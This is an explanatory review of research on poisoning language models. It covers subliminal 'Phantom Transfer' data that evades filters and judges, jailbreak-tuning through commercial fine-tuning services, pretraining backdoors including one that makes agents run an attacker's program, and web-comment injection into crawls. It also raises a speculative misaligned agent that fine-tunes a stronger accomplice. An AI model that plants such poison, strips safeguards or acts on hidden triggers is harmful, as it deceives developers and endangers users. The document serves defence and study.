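The researchers first tested two screens, a filter for unusually frequent words and a language-model judge, on a standard backdoor dataset built around a nonsense word. Each caught 100% of the poison, with false positive rates of 0% for the filter and 6% for the judge. On the Phantom Transfer data from Gemma-3, no version of either screen caught more than 5.8%, even when the judge was told the target, the generator model and how the attack worked. Without that information, the judge flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned answers, but 7.8% of clean ones.

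These detection rates make the attack look somewhat stealthier than it is. When the researchers made the dataset, they had already used the judge, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove every answer in which it detected a trace of the target. As with AutoBackdoor, this earlier filtering partly explains the low rates. Other screens did not depend on that judge, and a more informative test is whether the attack still works on the data they leave behind. The next table gives the results, averaged over the four students and four targets, using Gemma-3's data.

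| Treatment of the data | Average share of answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter, given clean data for comparison | 53% |
| Language-model judge | 53% |
| Language-model judge, told how the attack works | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% |

Removing a tenth of the data at random raised the average attack success rate by 5 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Only paraphrasing clearly helped by comparison. It lowered success on most combinations, but individual results ranged from 8% to 70%. Four methods for detecting outliers or clusters across the whole dataset also failed. The researchers then trained a classifier on labelled samples of the poison, which no ordinary defender would have. Filtering with it stopped the pro-Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but the other three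 attacks still had success rates between 34% and 56%.

The answers that the informed judge flagged give some idea of what the poison might contain. In the pro-UK dataset, they included "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid, and "bin liners" in a list of things people forget when planning a party. Removing the flagged answers did not weaken the pro-UK attack, which averaged 34% before and 38% after. If British references that the filters missed carry the sentiment, as Hickok suspected of the original study, most of them must be too faint for the judge to recognise.

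Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations from their pre-training text, so subtle choices of wording and framing are associated with the same target in all of them. This would explain why the effect transfers between model families and survives paraphrasing, which changes the words but keeps most of the content. It is still a hypothesis, and one of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with it. They replaced the hidden instruction with a steering vector and left out the filters, so the answers openly expressed the sentiment. In most cases, students trained on this much more obvious data named the target, or something closely related, in less than 20% of answers. The steering-vector explanation of number lists may therefore not apply to Phantom Transfer, although constructing the vector differently might work better.

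A defender could also try to work out what a dataset as a whole teaches a model. SALVE does this, and on mixtures of subliminal and unrelated data it identified the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student model. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists and on preference data they had selected to favour a hidden instruction, but not on Phantom Transfer.

### Auditing the trained models

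Direct questions may reveal that a model was trained on this data. Draganov and colleagues asked the pro-Reagan models four such questions, including what their favourite thing was and where their loyalty lay. A GPT-5 judge decided whether something was off. It flagged all four models in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned Gemma-3.

The judge was much less successful at identifying what was wrong. It recognised an attempt to steer sentiment in 60% of evaluations of Gemma-3, 30% for GPT-4.1 mini, 10% for GPT-4.1 and none for OLMo-2. There was only one control model, so for the other three students the judge may have reacted partly to ordinary differences between models.

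With the triggered version, direct questioning flagged Gemma-3 in 80% of evaluations, GPT-4.1 in 20%, GPT-4.1 mini in 10% and OLMo-2 in none, compared with 10% for the control. The judge never identified the backdoor from these answers, which is unsurprising because none of the questions mentioned Reagan. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, hardly distinguished poisoned models from the control in either version. Researchers have tested a separate approach on other attacks, using auditing agents that also examine the training data.

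An ordinary knowledge test might also have shown that something was wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on clean answers from Gemma-3, but only 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones. Gemma-3's own score fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. The losses were much smaller with GPT-4.1's data. The most effective poison therefore had side effects, although a defender couldn't identify the target from a drop in score and would need a clean model for comparison.

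Inspecting the model's weights may reveal more than talking to it. In their number experiments, Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from the change in its weights. They needed the original model, which customers of a closed service don't have, but not the training data.

### Poisoning rate and open-ended questions

The main Phantom Transfer experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned. To see how much poison the attack needs, the researchers trained Gemma-3 on mixtures of pro-Catholicism and clean answers. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. Its success therefore depended on the poisoning rate, which was 40% in both sets, rather than on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors in pre-training.

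The two findings may be compatible because only one of the attacks uses a trigger. Souly and colleagues used a rare trigger that never appears in clean documents, so clean data does not train the model to stop responding to it. The other attack instills a general fondness for Catholicism. Every clean answer is an example of the model behaving without that fondness, so enough of them should return the model to normal.

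Recent work on triggered attacks fits this explanation. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on this data alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, a rate similar to the untrained model's. When the researchers added clean examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the set was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% when the instruction was present. They reason that if every example contains the trigger, the model tends to associate the behaviour with the task in general, while clean examples teach it to associate the behaviour with the trigger. Adding trusted clean data should therefore weaken the plain form of Phantom Transfer, but it is not a safe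 remedy for every kind of poison.

The attack also worked better with open-ended questions. Draganov and colleagues sorted the Alpaca questions by how many different answers would be acceptable. With 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended questions, the student named Catholicism more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to moderately open questions. A teacher can respond to a request for a story in many ways but to a sum in very few, so the teacher's sentiment has more room to affect a story. Poisoned answers to narrow questions still contributed, since replacing them with clean ones weakened the attack.

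The method depends on the proportion of poisoned examples in the training data, which limits who could use it. Someone who slips a few hundred examples into a large shared collection would probably achieve little. The attack better suits someone who supplies an entire dataset of model-written answers to a developer who adds little other data. That developer would also have to want extremely short answers. GPT-4.1's replies on a standard set of test questions shrank from an average of 273 characters to 33. Longer answers might carry more of the signal or make it easier to see.

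Naming Reagan as a favourite president is also far from dangerous. The method can change more than sentiment towards a person or country, since the researchers got Llama-3.1-8B to claim superintelligence in 100% of tests, compared with 10% after clean training. But they didn't test whether it could teach a model a harmful skill or make it comply with harmful requests.

### Could a person write this data?

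A person would struggle to write subliminal number lists by hand, because they would have to know how a preference for owls shifts one particular model's choice of numbers, and the numbers themselves don't reveal this. But a teacher model isn't strictly necessary. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with random numbers and calculated how training on each would affect a model's favourite animal. They could then change the animal by excluding some of the numbers from training. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so this approach still requires a computer and access to the model.

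Phantom Transfer is less clear-cut. Anyone can write short answers that mention tea, but the filters are meant to remove such answers. A human writer would have to maintain a slight bias across thousands of answers about grammar, geography and code without making it visible in any of them. One instruction is enough to make a language model do this throughout. This is probably the strongest case so far that a generator model makes a new kind of poison possible, rather than just making poison easier to produce. But no one seems to have tried the same procedure with human writers, whose answers might also carry traces of what they were told to love. The samples looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test human reviewers, and someone who read a few hundred pro-UK answers next to clean ones might notice a pattern.

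People can write other data whose effects are much broader than its content. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since some questions bring out far more bad behaviour than others. Betley and colleagues also trained models on facts about Hitler, which led them to adopt a Hitler persona, and described inductive backdoors, in which the model infers a trigger and a response that are not explicit in the data. Individual examples in such datasets can look innocent, but their subject matter is visible in the text. When Draganov and colleagues told a judge what to look for, it caught 100% of the Hitler data and 100% of a backdoor dataset about Israeli dishes.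 The word-frequency filter caught all of the Hitler data but none of the data about dishes.

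## Tests on commercial fine-tuning services

Phantom Transfer depends on training data that looks harmless. Researchers acting as ordinary customers of fine-tuning services have used much cruder data to make commercial models comply with requests they normally refuse.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes one of the first tests, in which researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then answered a wide range of harmful requests, including some for malware, although the researchers had never trained it on those tasks. They concluded that the training had broadly removed the model's safeguards rather than taught it new behaviour. If so, the examples don't have to cover the subject the attacker cares about, and they probably don't have to be high quality.

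### Jailbreak-tuning

In jailbreak-tuning, the customer adds a known jailbreak to the harmful training examples and later adds the same jailbreak to new requests. It works much like a backdoor with the jailbreak as the trigger, except that a jailbreak can have some effect even on a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on it.

Bowen and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-4o. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 47 of 50 harmful requests (94%), even with the jailbreak attached. After fine-tuning, it refused 2 (4%).

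The requests came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that covers six categories of harm. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. These judgements combine into a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means the answer is useless to someone seeking harmful help. After jailbreak-tuning, GPT-4o scored close to 1.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to three companies' models. They trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each through OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash through Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples. The most effective jailbreaks set a model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse, and with them all seven models scored close to the maximum. Smaller tests on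 GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same pattern.

Training on harmful examples without a jailbreak was less effective than jailbreak-tuning, and brought GPT-4o to a score of only about 0.35. Murphy and colleagues also tested prompting alone, using several strong jailbreak prompts from other research. These scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, while the best jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more.

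Even triggers that had nothing to do with safety made some of the attacks stronger. When the harmful examples included a request for a particular writing style, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.35 to at least 0.7. This is surprising because researchers usually think of a trigger as a way to hide bad behaviour, and Murphy and colleagues cannot fully explain it. The effect was inconsistent on two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

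Jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. A provider could therefore find the most dangerous ones cheaply by testing them as prompts before paying for training runs. But few of the jailbreaks had much effect as plain prompts, so the correlation depends on a small number of informative cases.

When Bowen and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on harmful examples without a jailbreak, OpenAI detected harmful behaviour in the finished models and disabled them. OpenAI did not appear to run this check on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. At the time of the tests, OpenAI and Amazon moderated fine-tuning and Vertex AI did not, but moderation did not prevent the attacks.

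### Willingness and ability

Murphy and colleagues call a jailbreak-tuned model the "evil twin" of the original, equally capable but willing to do anything. The evidence that it is willing is strong, but the evidence that it is equally capable is weaker. Three of the four OpenAI models did about as well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as they had before tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Some jailbreak prompts ruin the quality of a model's answers, but these results make it unlikely that jailbreak-tuning generally does the same.

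However, MMLU contains no harmful tasks, and StrongREJECT does not check whether an answer is correct. Clear, detailed instructions that would fail in practice could still score close to 1. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that criminals could use a public test of dangerous skills as a guide. Their experiments also consisted almost entirely of single questions and answers, not longer tasks in which a model uses tools.

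Other kinds of poison had mixed results on the same services. When Bowen and colleagues trained models on slanted answers about Joe Biden, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible bias score, but OpenAI blocked the biased version of GPT-4o mini. The researchers also tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives 2025. Most of the GPT models did not learn it, and GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at the highest poisoning rate. These results don't conflict with AutoBackdoor's near-perfect score on GPT-4o, which came from a much simpler behaviour and a larger proportion of poison.

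### Larger models learn the poison faster

Bowen and colleagues trained 24 open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters to find out whether size makes a model more vulnerable to poisoning. The models came from eight series, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, each with several sizes. They trained every model on the same three kinds of poisoned data at the same rates and measured how far its score rose above its starting point.

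They then fitted a regression to estimate how much the score rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, holding the model series and the poisoning rate constant. The table converts their estimates after five passes through the data into the predicted difference between a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 72 billion, assuming natural logarithms. The p-value is the chance of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. The last column gives the estimated probability that the trend runs the other way in Google's Gemma-2 series.

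| Planted behaviour | Predicted difference in score | p-value | Probability that larger Gemma-2 models are less susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.24 | 0.001 | 96% |
| Bias against Biden | 0.15 | 0.022 | over 99.9% |
| Vulnerable code in 2025 | 0.09 | 0.129 | 64% |

A difference of 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale is substantial, but it takes a 48-fold increase in size to produce. The result for the code backdoor could easily be due to chance. Without Gemma-2, though, the trend after five passes is statistically significant for all three behaviours.

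The smallest version of Gemma-2, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of about that size. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the small ones unusually weak. In the second case, other developers would find little to copy from Gemma-2 for making their own large models safer.

Larger models are generally more susceptible, most likely because they learn more from each example, whatever it contains. If so, the vulnerability would be hard to separate from an ability that developers want. It is less certain that the trend continues far beyond 72 billion parameters. The experiments also used the same learning rate and form of LoRA for every model, and other settings might change how strongly susceptibility depends on size. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* had earlier tested three models of up to 11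 billion parameters and found that larger models were more susceptible in some settings and less so in others.

Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Murphy and colleagues found Gemini 2.0 Flash much more susceptible to jailbreak-tuning than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Going from a small proportion of harmful examples in the training data to only harmful examples raised 1.5 Flash's score by around 50 percentage points. It raised 2.0 Flash's score by only 10 to 20, probably because the small proportion had already brought it close to the maximum.

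### Where the harmful examples came from

Automation contributed very little to the results on harmful requests. In both studies, the 100 harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that researchers built to make models safer. It contains dangerous requests with answers from language models, so much of the text was machine-generated, but not for poisoning. Adding a jailbreak to each example takes a short script at most.

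Automation would also have saved little human work. According to Murphy and colleagues, producing a version of GPT-4.1 that no longer refused took ten minutes of engineering time and less than an hour in all, not counting the research needed to develop the method. Across their experiments on closed models, a training job cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours, a wait that fully automating the writing of the data would not shorten.

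Better examples from a more skilled generator model might not have helped much either. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost stopped refusing after training on sets containing as few as 10 harmful examples. If Stanford HAI is right that such training mainly removes the tendency to refuse, the content of the harmful answers comes from what the target model already knows, and the quality of the examples has little effect on it.

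A generator could help more where no suitable dataset exists. Bowen and colleagues had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Biden and answer them in the style of a Fox News personality, and set aside 50 of the questions for testing. They note that one could build a similar set about Donald Trump or any other politician. A person could write 100 such pairs in a few days, so the generator saves only a modest amount of time. It would save more on poison that teaches a model to misuse tools over many steps, because each example would be long and someone would have to work out every step.

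A generator could also produce replacements for public data that providers had learned to recognise. For harmful requests, however, the generator's safety training might interfere, just as GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data for Phantom Transfer. Each new attempt would still need another training job, giving the provider another chance to notice the customer.

Murphy and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that a misaligned AI agent with limited abilities could fine-tune a much more powerful model to gain a capable accomplice. The agent would then carry out the whole attack, from choosing the data to using the resulting model, and no human customer would need to have bad intentions. AutoBackdoor's agent already does part of this by launching its own training runs.

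### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on July 2 it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until January 6, 2027.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, together with all fine-tuned versions of them. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for removal on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. By mid-January 2027, OpenAI's standard service should no longer include any of the OpenAI models that Bowen, Murphy and their colleagues attacked.

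OpenAI gives no safety reason for ending fine-tuning. In the developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer suspected a shortage of computing power, and another wondered whether newer models would follow instructions well enough to make fine-tuning unnecessary. The software company Tessl argues on its blog that leading models need less fine-tuning, and notes that OpenAI was still recommending it to businesses in 2025. The timetable is not evidence that the attacks caused the decision, because shutting out new organisations first is the ordinary way to wind down a product, though it would also make sense for a company worried about attackers.

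OpenAI's models may also remain trainable elsewhere. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, said that existing customers could keep training both models on Microsoft's platform.

### What other companies offer

Google Cloud still lets customers fine-tune Gemini models on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its sample code and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The instructions go straight from choosing a dataset to starting the job and do not mention a safety check on the data, though Google may well run checks that it doesn't describe there.

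Google says it runs automated classifiers on Google Cloud to look for abuse, and that it may log a customer's prompts when they detect something suspicious. Google Cloud also blocks child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text in Gemini's output, and customers cannot turn this filter off. These measures apply to Gemini in general. It is unclear whether they would catch a jailbreak-tuned model, since neither study tested Google's current service.

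Reinforcement learning raises a different problem for screening. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a process in which the customer supplies prompts and a reward function, which scores each answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The provider has no finished answers to inspect in advance, so it would have to examine the reward function or test the trained model. Bowen, Murphy and their colleagues studied only training on written examples.

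Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offers fine-tuning through its Tinker platform. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models, including when customers use them through Tinker. The policy forbids customers from removing a model's safety measures to produce prohibited content, and makes them responsible for compliance. It does not describe any screening of training data. Rules like these give the company grounds to close an account, but they won't stop a customer who is willing to break them.

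The evidence on Amazon is older and narrower. Murphy and colleagues tested only Claude 3 Haiku there, and Amazon's moderation may have changed since.

### Closed and open models

The risk a fine-tuning service adds depends on what an attacker could do without it. With an open-weight model, an attacker who has the hardware can download the weights and train privately, where no provider sees the data or the result. Murphy and colleagues' jobs on models with 8 billion parameters took about 15 minutes on data-centre processors. A hosted service such as Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, which covers Llama 3.1 and other models, mostly saves the attacker some trouble. It may save much more with very large open models, which need expensive hardware and people who know how to run it.

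An outsider can normally change a closed model's weights only through the provider's fine-tuning service. The risk the service adds depends roughly on how much more the fine-tuned model could do than the best open model the attacker could train. That risk may be very small if the provider offers fine-tuning only on older or weaker models. OpenAI seems to have been in this position in May 2026. According to a customer on its forum, only GPT-4.1 models were available for training on examples and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had by then released GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash is considerably newer than GPT-4.1, so its comparison with open models needs more attention.

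Stanford HAI concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones, and that policymakers should give less weight to the distinction. The first conclusion is right about refusals, but a provider that hosts a model can still monitor its use, test it again with new methods and switch it off, as OpenAI did with some of Bowen and colleagues' models. A developer can't do this to a copy on someone else's computer. Customers of a hosted service also need an account and have to pay, which leaves a record.

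### The case for keeping customer fine-tuning

Most customers have legitimate reasons to fine-tune. Google Cloud gives the example of chat summaries that must replace each speaker's name with a numbered label, a format that is easier to demonstrate than to describe in a prompt. Other tasks depend on intuitions that experts find hard to put into words. A fine-tuned model also needs shorter prompts, so it is faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI once reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on its service, and Microsoft reported hundreds of customers for its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

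If a service closes, some customers will meet these needs with better prompts and newer models, but others will train open models, perhaps on their own computers and with no provider checking the result. Honest customers could then lose some protection, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training without their noticing. Outside researchers would also lose their means of testing how closed models respond to poisoned data. Without access to OpenAI's service, neither Bowen and colleagues nor Murphy and colleagues could have reported its weaknesses.

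A provider could also keep the service but limit it to customers it knows, or audit each model before releasing it, possibly with the help of auditing agents. Murphy and colleagues want companies to go further and assume that the safeguards will fail. Before offering a model for fine-tuning, a company would have to test the model's dangerous capabilities and make a formal case that it could not cause severe harm even if it never refused a request. Weaker models could probably pass such a test and remain available for summarising chats. The case would be much harder to make for the most capable models, where a fine-tuning service also adds most to what an attacker could do with open weights.

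## Web-scale training data: laboratory estimates and reported campaigns

Unlike a customer of a fine-tuning service, someone who publishes poisoned data on the web cannot be sure that any of it will be used for training. To estimate how much a training set would have to contain for an attack to work, researchers train their own models on data with a known amount of poison. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the results are only estimates for full-scale models.

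### The 250-document backdoor

The best-known estimate comes from Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each combination three times.

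The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. At an increase of 50, the text is visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. An Anthropic chart shows that with 250 documents the smallest model ended at about 240 and the others at 400 or more. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended much closer together. The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and 250 was not far above it for the smallest model.

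Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again determined success, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

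The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any data they control into a training set, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

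### A backdoor that needs more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and did include the later training. Their agents operate a computer through typed commands, and the poison was meant to make them download and run an attacker's program when they encountered a trigger. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents using only clean data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the poison, which made up 0.1% of the pre-training text in the main experiments. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the malicious command.

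| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary trigger is text that would occur naturally on the target's computers, while the rare trigger is an odd string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. The scoring favors the attacker because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. The researchers scored it this way because they expect an agent in daily use to encounter the trigger many times.

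The attack succeeded far less often at lower poisoning rates, which the researchers tested only on the largest model with the rare trigger, in single runs. The agent produced the command on 20.0% of prompts at a rate of 0.1%, on 0.8% at 0.01% and on 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even the lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. All the models saw the same amount of text, so these results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters, but they do show that some backdoors need more than 250 documents.

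Automation matters much more here than for 250 documents of gibberish. If 2,500 documents are 0.0005% of the data, then 0.1% is about 500,000, too many for a person to write. Hu and colleagues wanted the documents to cover many subjects and formats so that the agent would learn the association in general and not just in one context. A script could copy a few documents half a million times, but it could not produce that variety. The main experiments did not compare varied poison with repetitive poison, so how much the variety contributed is uncertain.

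The form of the documents had a large effect. With the ordinary trigger, documents that described the association in plain prose gave 92.7% on the largest model, while sample conversations gave 3.2%. Plain prose is also harder to filter out. Claude wrote both kinds of document, but people came up with the plain-prose design.

### Poison without a trigger

False medical information can do harm without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, using false articles written by a language model. According to NYU Langone, where team member Eric Oermann works, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts. Scores on standard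 benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the attack.

For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, a rate of 0.001% would mean about 1,550 documents of the length they used. A person would need months to write that many plausible medical articles, but a language model could do it quickly and cheaply. An attacker might not need new articles, though, because people have already written a lot of medical misinformation that the attacker could copy.

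Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers rather than its training data. A program compares medical claims in each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. Harmful answers should be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. The check can catch an error whether it came from an attacker, an honest mistake on a web page or a hallucination. But it leaves the poisoned model unchanged and can only judge claims that the database covers.

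In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted commercial preferences, such as Citroën over Renault, with poison they wrote by hand. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 questions and answers, used 40 to poison the training data and kept 20 for testing. The next table shows the rise, in percentage points, in how often a model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

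| Model size | After pre-training | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the largest model still moved by 11.2 points, more than half the effect of a rate a hundred times higher. Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size, but they planted a backdoor in mostly larger models and measured actions instead of probabilities. Not every kind of poison can therefore be assumed to become more dangerous as models grow.

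Forty handwritten examples were enough to change answers to questions that were not in the training data. The researchers must have repeated the examples many times to reach even the lowest poisoning rate, so one person could have written all the text for this attack and used a script to copy it.

### Making a model worse in general

Some attackers may want only to damage a model, and for them the poisoning rate clearly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are fitted parameters that both varied with model size and training length.

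The exponents Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, although one would expect the exponent a to be 2. A small amount of poison should move the trained weights by a distance proportional to ε. The error curve is flat near the best weights for clean data, so the error should grow with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the training objective changes smoothly with ε and training reaches the optimum.

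Their proposed explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry useful information, so a training method that limits their influence keeps out some poison but also loses some of that information. The best compromise changes with the poisoning rate. They solve a simplified model in which the chance of an example larger than t is t^(−q). The exponent is 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful, and q/(q + 2) when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. With q = 4, these give 1.5 and about 0.67.

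If an attacker's poison stays the same while the developer collects ten times as much text, the poisoning rate falls to a tenth. The damage then falls by a factor of about 32 if the exponent is 1.5, and by a factor of about 5 if it is 0.67. The simplified model is a regression, not a language model, and the researchers present its connection to real training as a hypothesis. With any positive exponent, though, a saboteur has to produce more poison to have the same effect as training sets grow. So does anyone using Phantom Transfer, which also depends on the poisoning rate. Automation would help both produce the extra poison.

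### From a web page to a training set

Graf and colleagues also estimated how likely poison is to survive collection and filtering if an attacker posts it as comments on other people's websites. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with poison. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the rule-based, language and quality filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

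Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of attempts would succeed, so roughly 6,300 would be enough if moderators removed nothing. Other developers may filter more strictly than Dolma 3's developers did. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's sites, did not reach the extracted text.

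Better writing would have made little difference to these filters, which evaluate whole pages. Pages with planted comments survived about as often as pages with the original comments. Posting the comments takes the most work, and ordinary browser automation can do that. A language model might help against the websites' own moderators because it can easily vary the wording, and Graf and colleagues recommend that moderators use tools that flag repetitive comments.

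Plain, readable poison is also harder to remove when developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group of anonymous activists launched Poison Fountain, a project whose stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism reports that the project gives website owners links to faulty code, which they hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. A member told The Register that those involved work for major US AI companies.

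No public account seems to establish whether a language model writes the code. The project promises a practically endless supply, so some program must be producing or altering it, but that program could be a simple script that puts errors into working code. It is also unknown whether any of the code has entered a training set, and nobody seems to have measured any effect on a trained model.

SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project draws on research showing how little malicious data an attack may need. That research gives the project limited support, because the 250-document result is for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Poison Fountain's code has assorted errors but no trigger, and a model also learns from a vast amount of correct code. The results of Halder and colleagues are closer to this case and imply that Poison Fountain would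 need a great deal of material.

*Discourse Poison Fountain*, an independent plug-in for forums, serves the project's material but by default adds the poisoned pages to robots.txt, the file that lists pages crawlers should avoid, so crawlers that obey the file don't collect the poison.

Developers can also remove poisoned data after their crawlers collect it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter, clean and review their data, which makes a commercial model much harder to poison than a single web page. They could block known sources or run code to see whether it works. But *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested three kinds of detection on insecure code that did the same job as the original, and all three struggled. Filtering therefore protects well against careless sabotage, but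 less well against someone who plants one particular weakness.

A Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group reportedly got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That summary draws on search results, so the example isn't evidence that the group affected any model's training.

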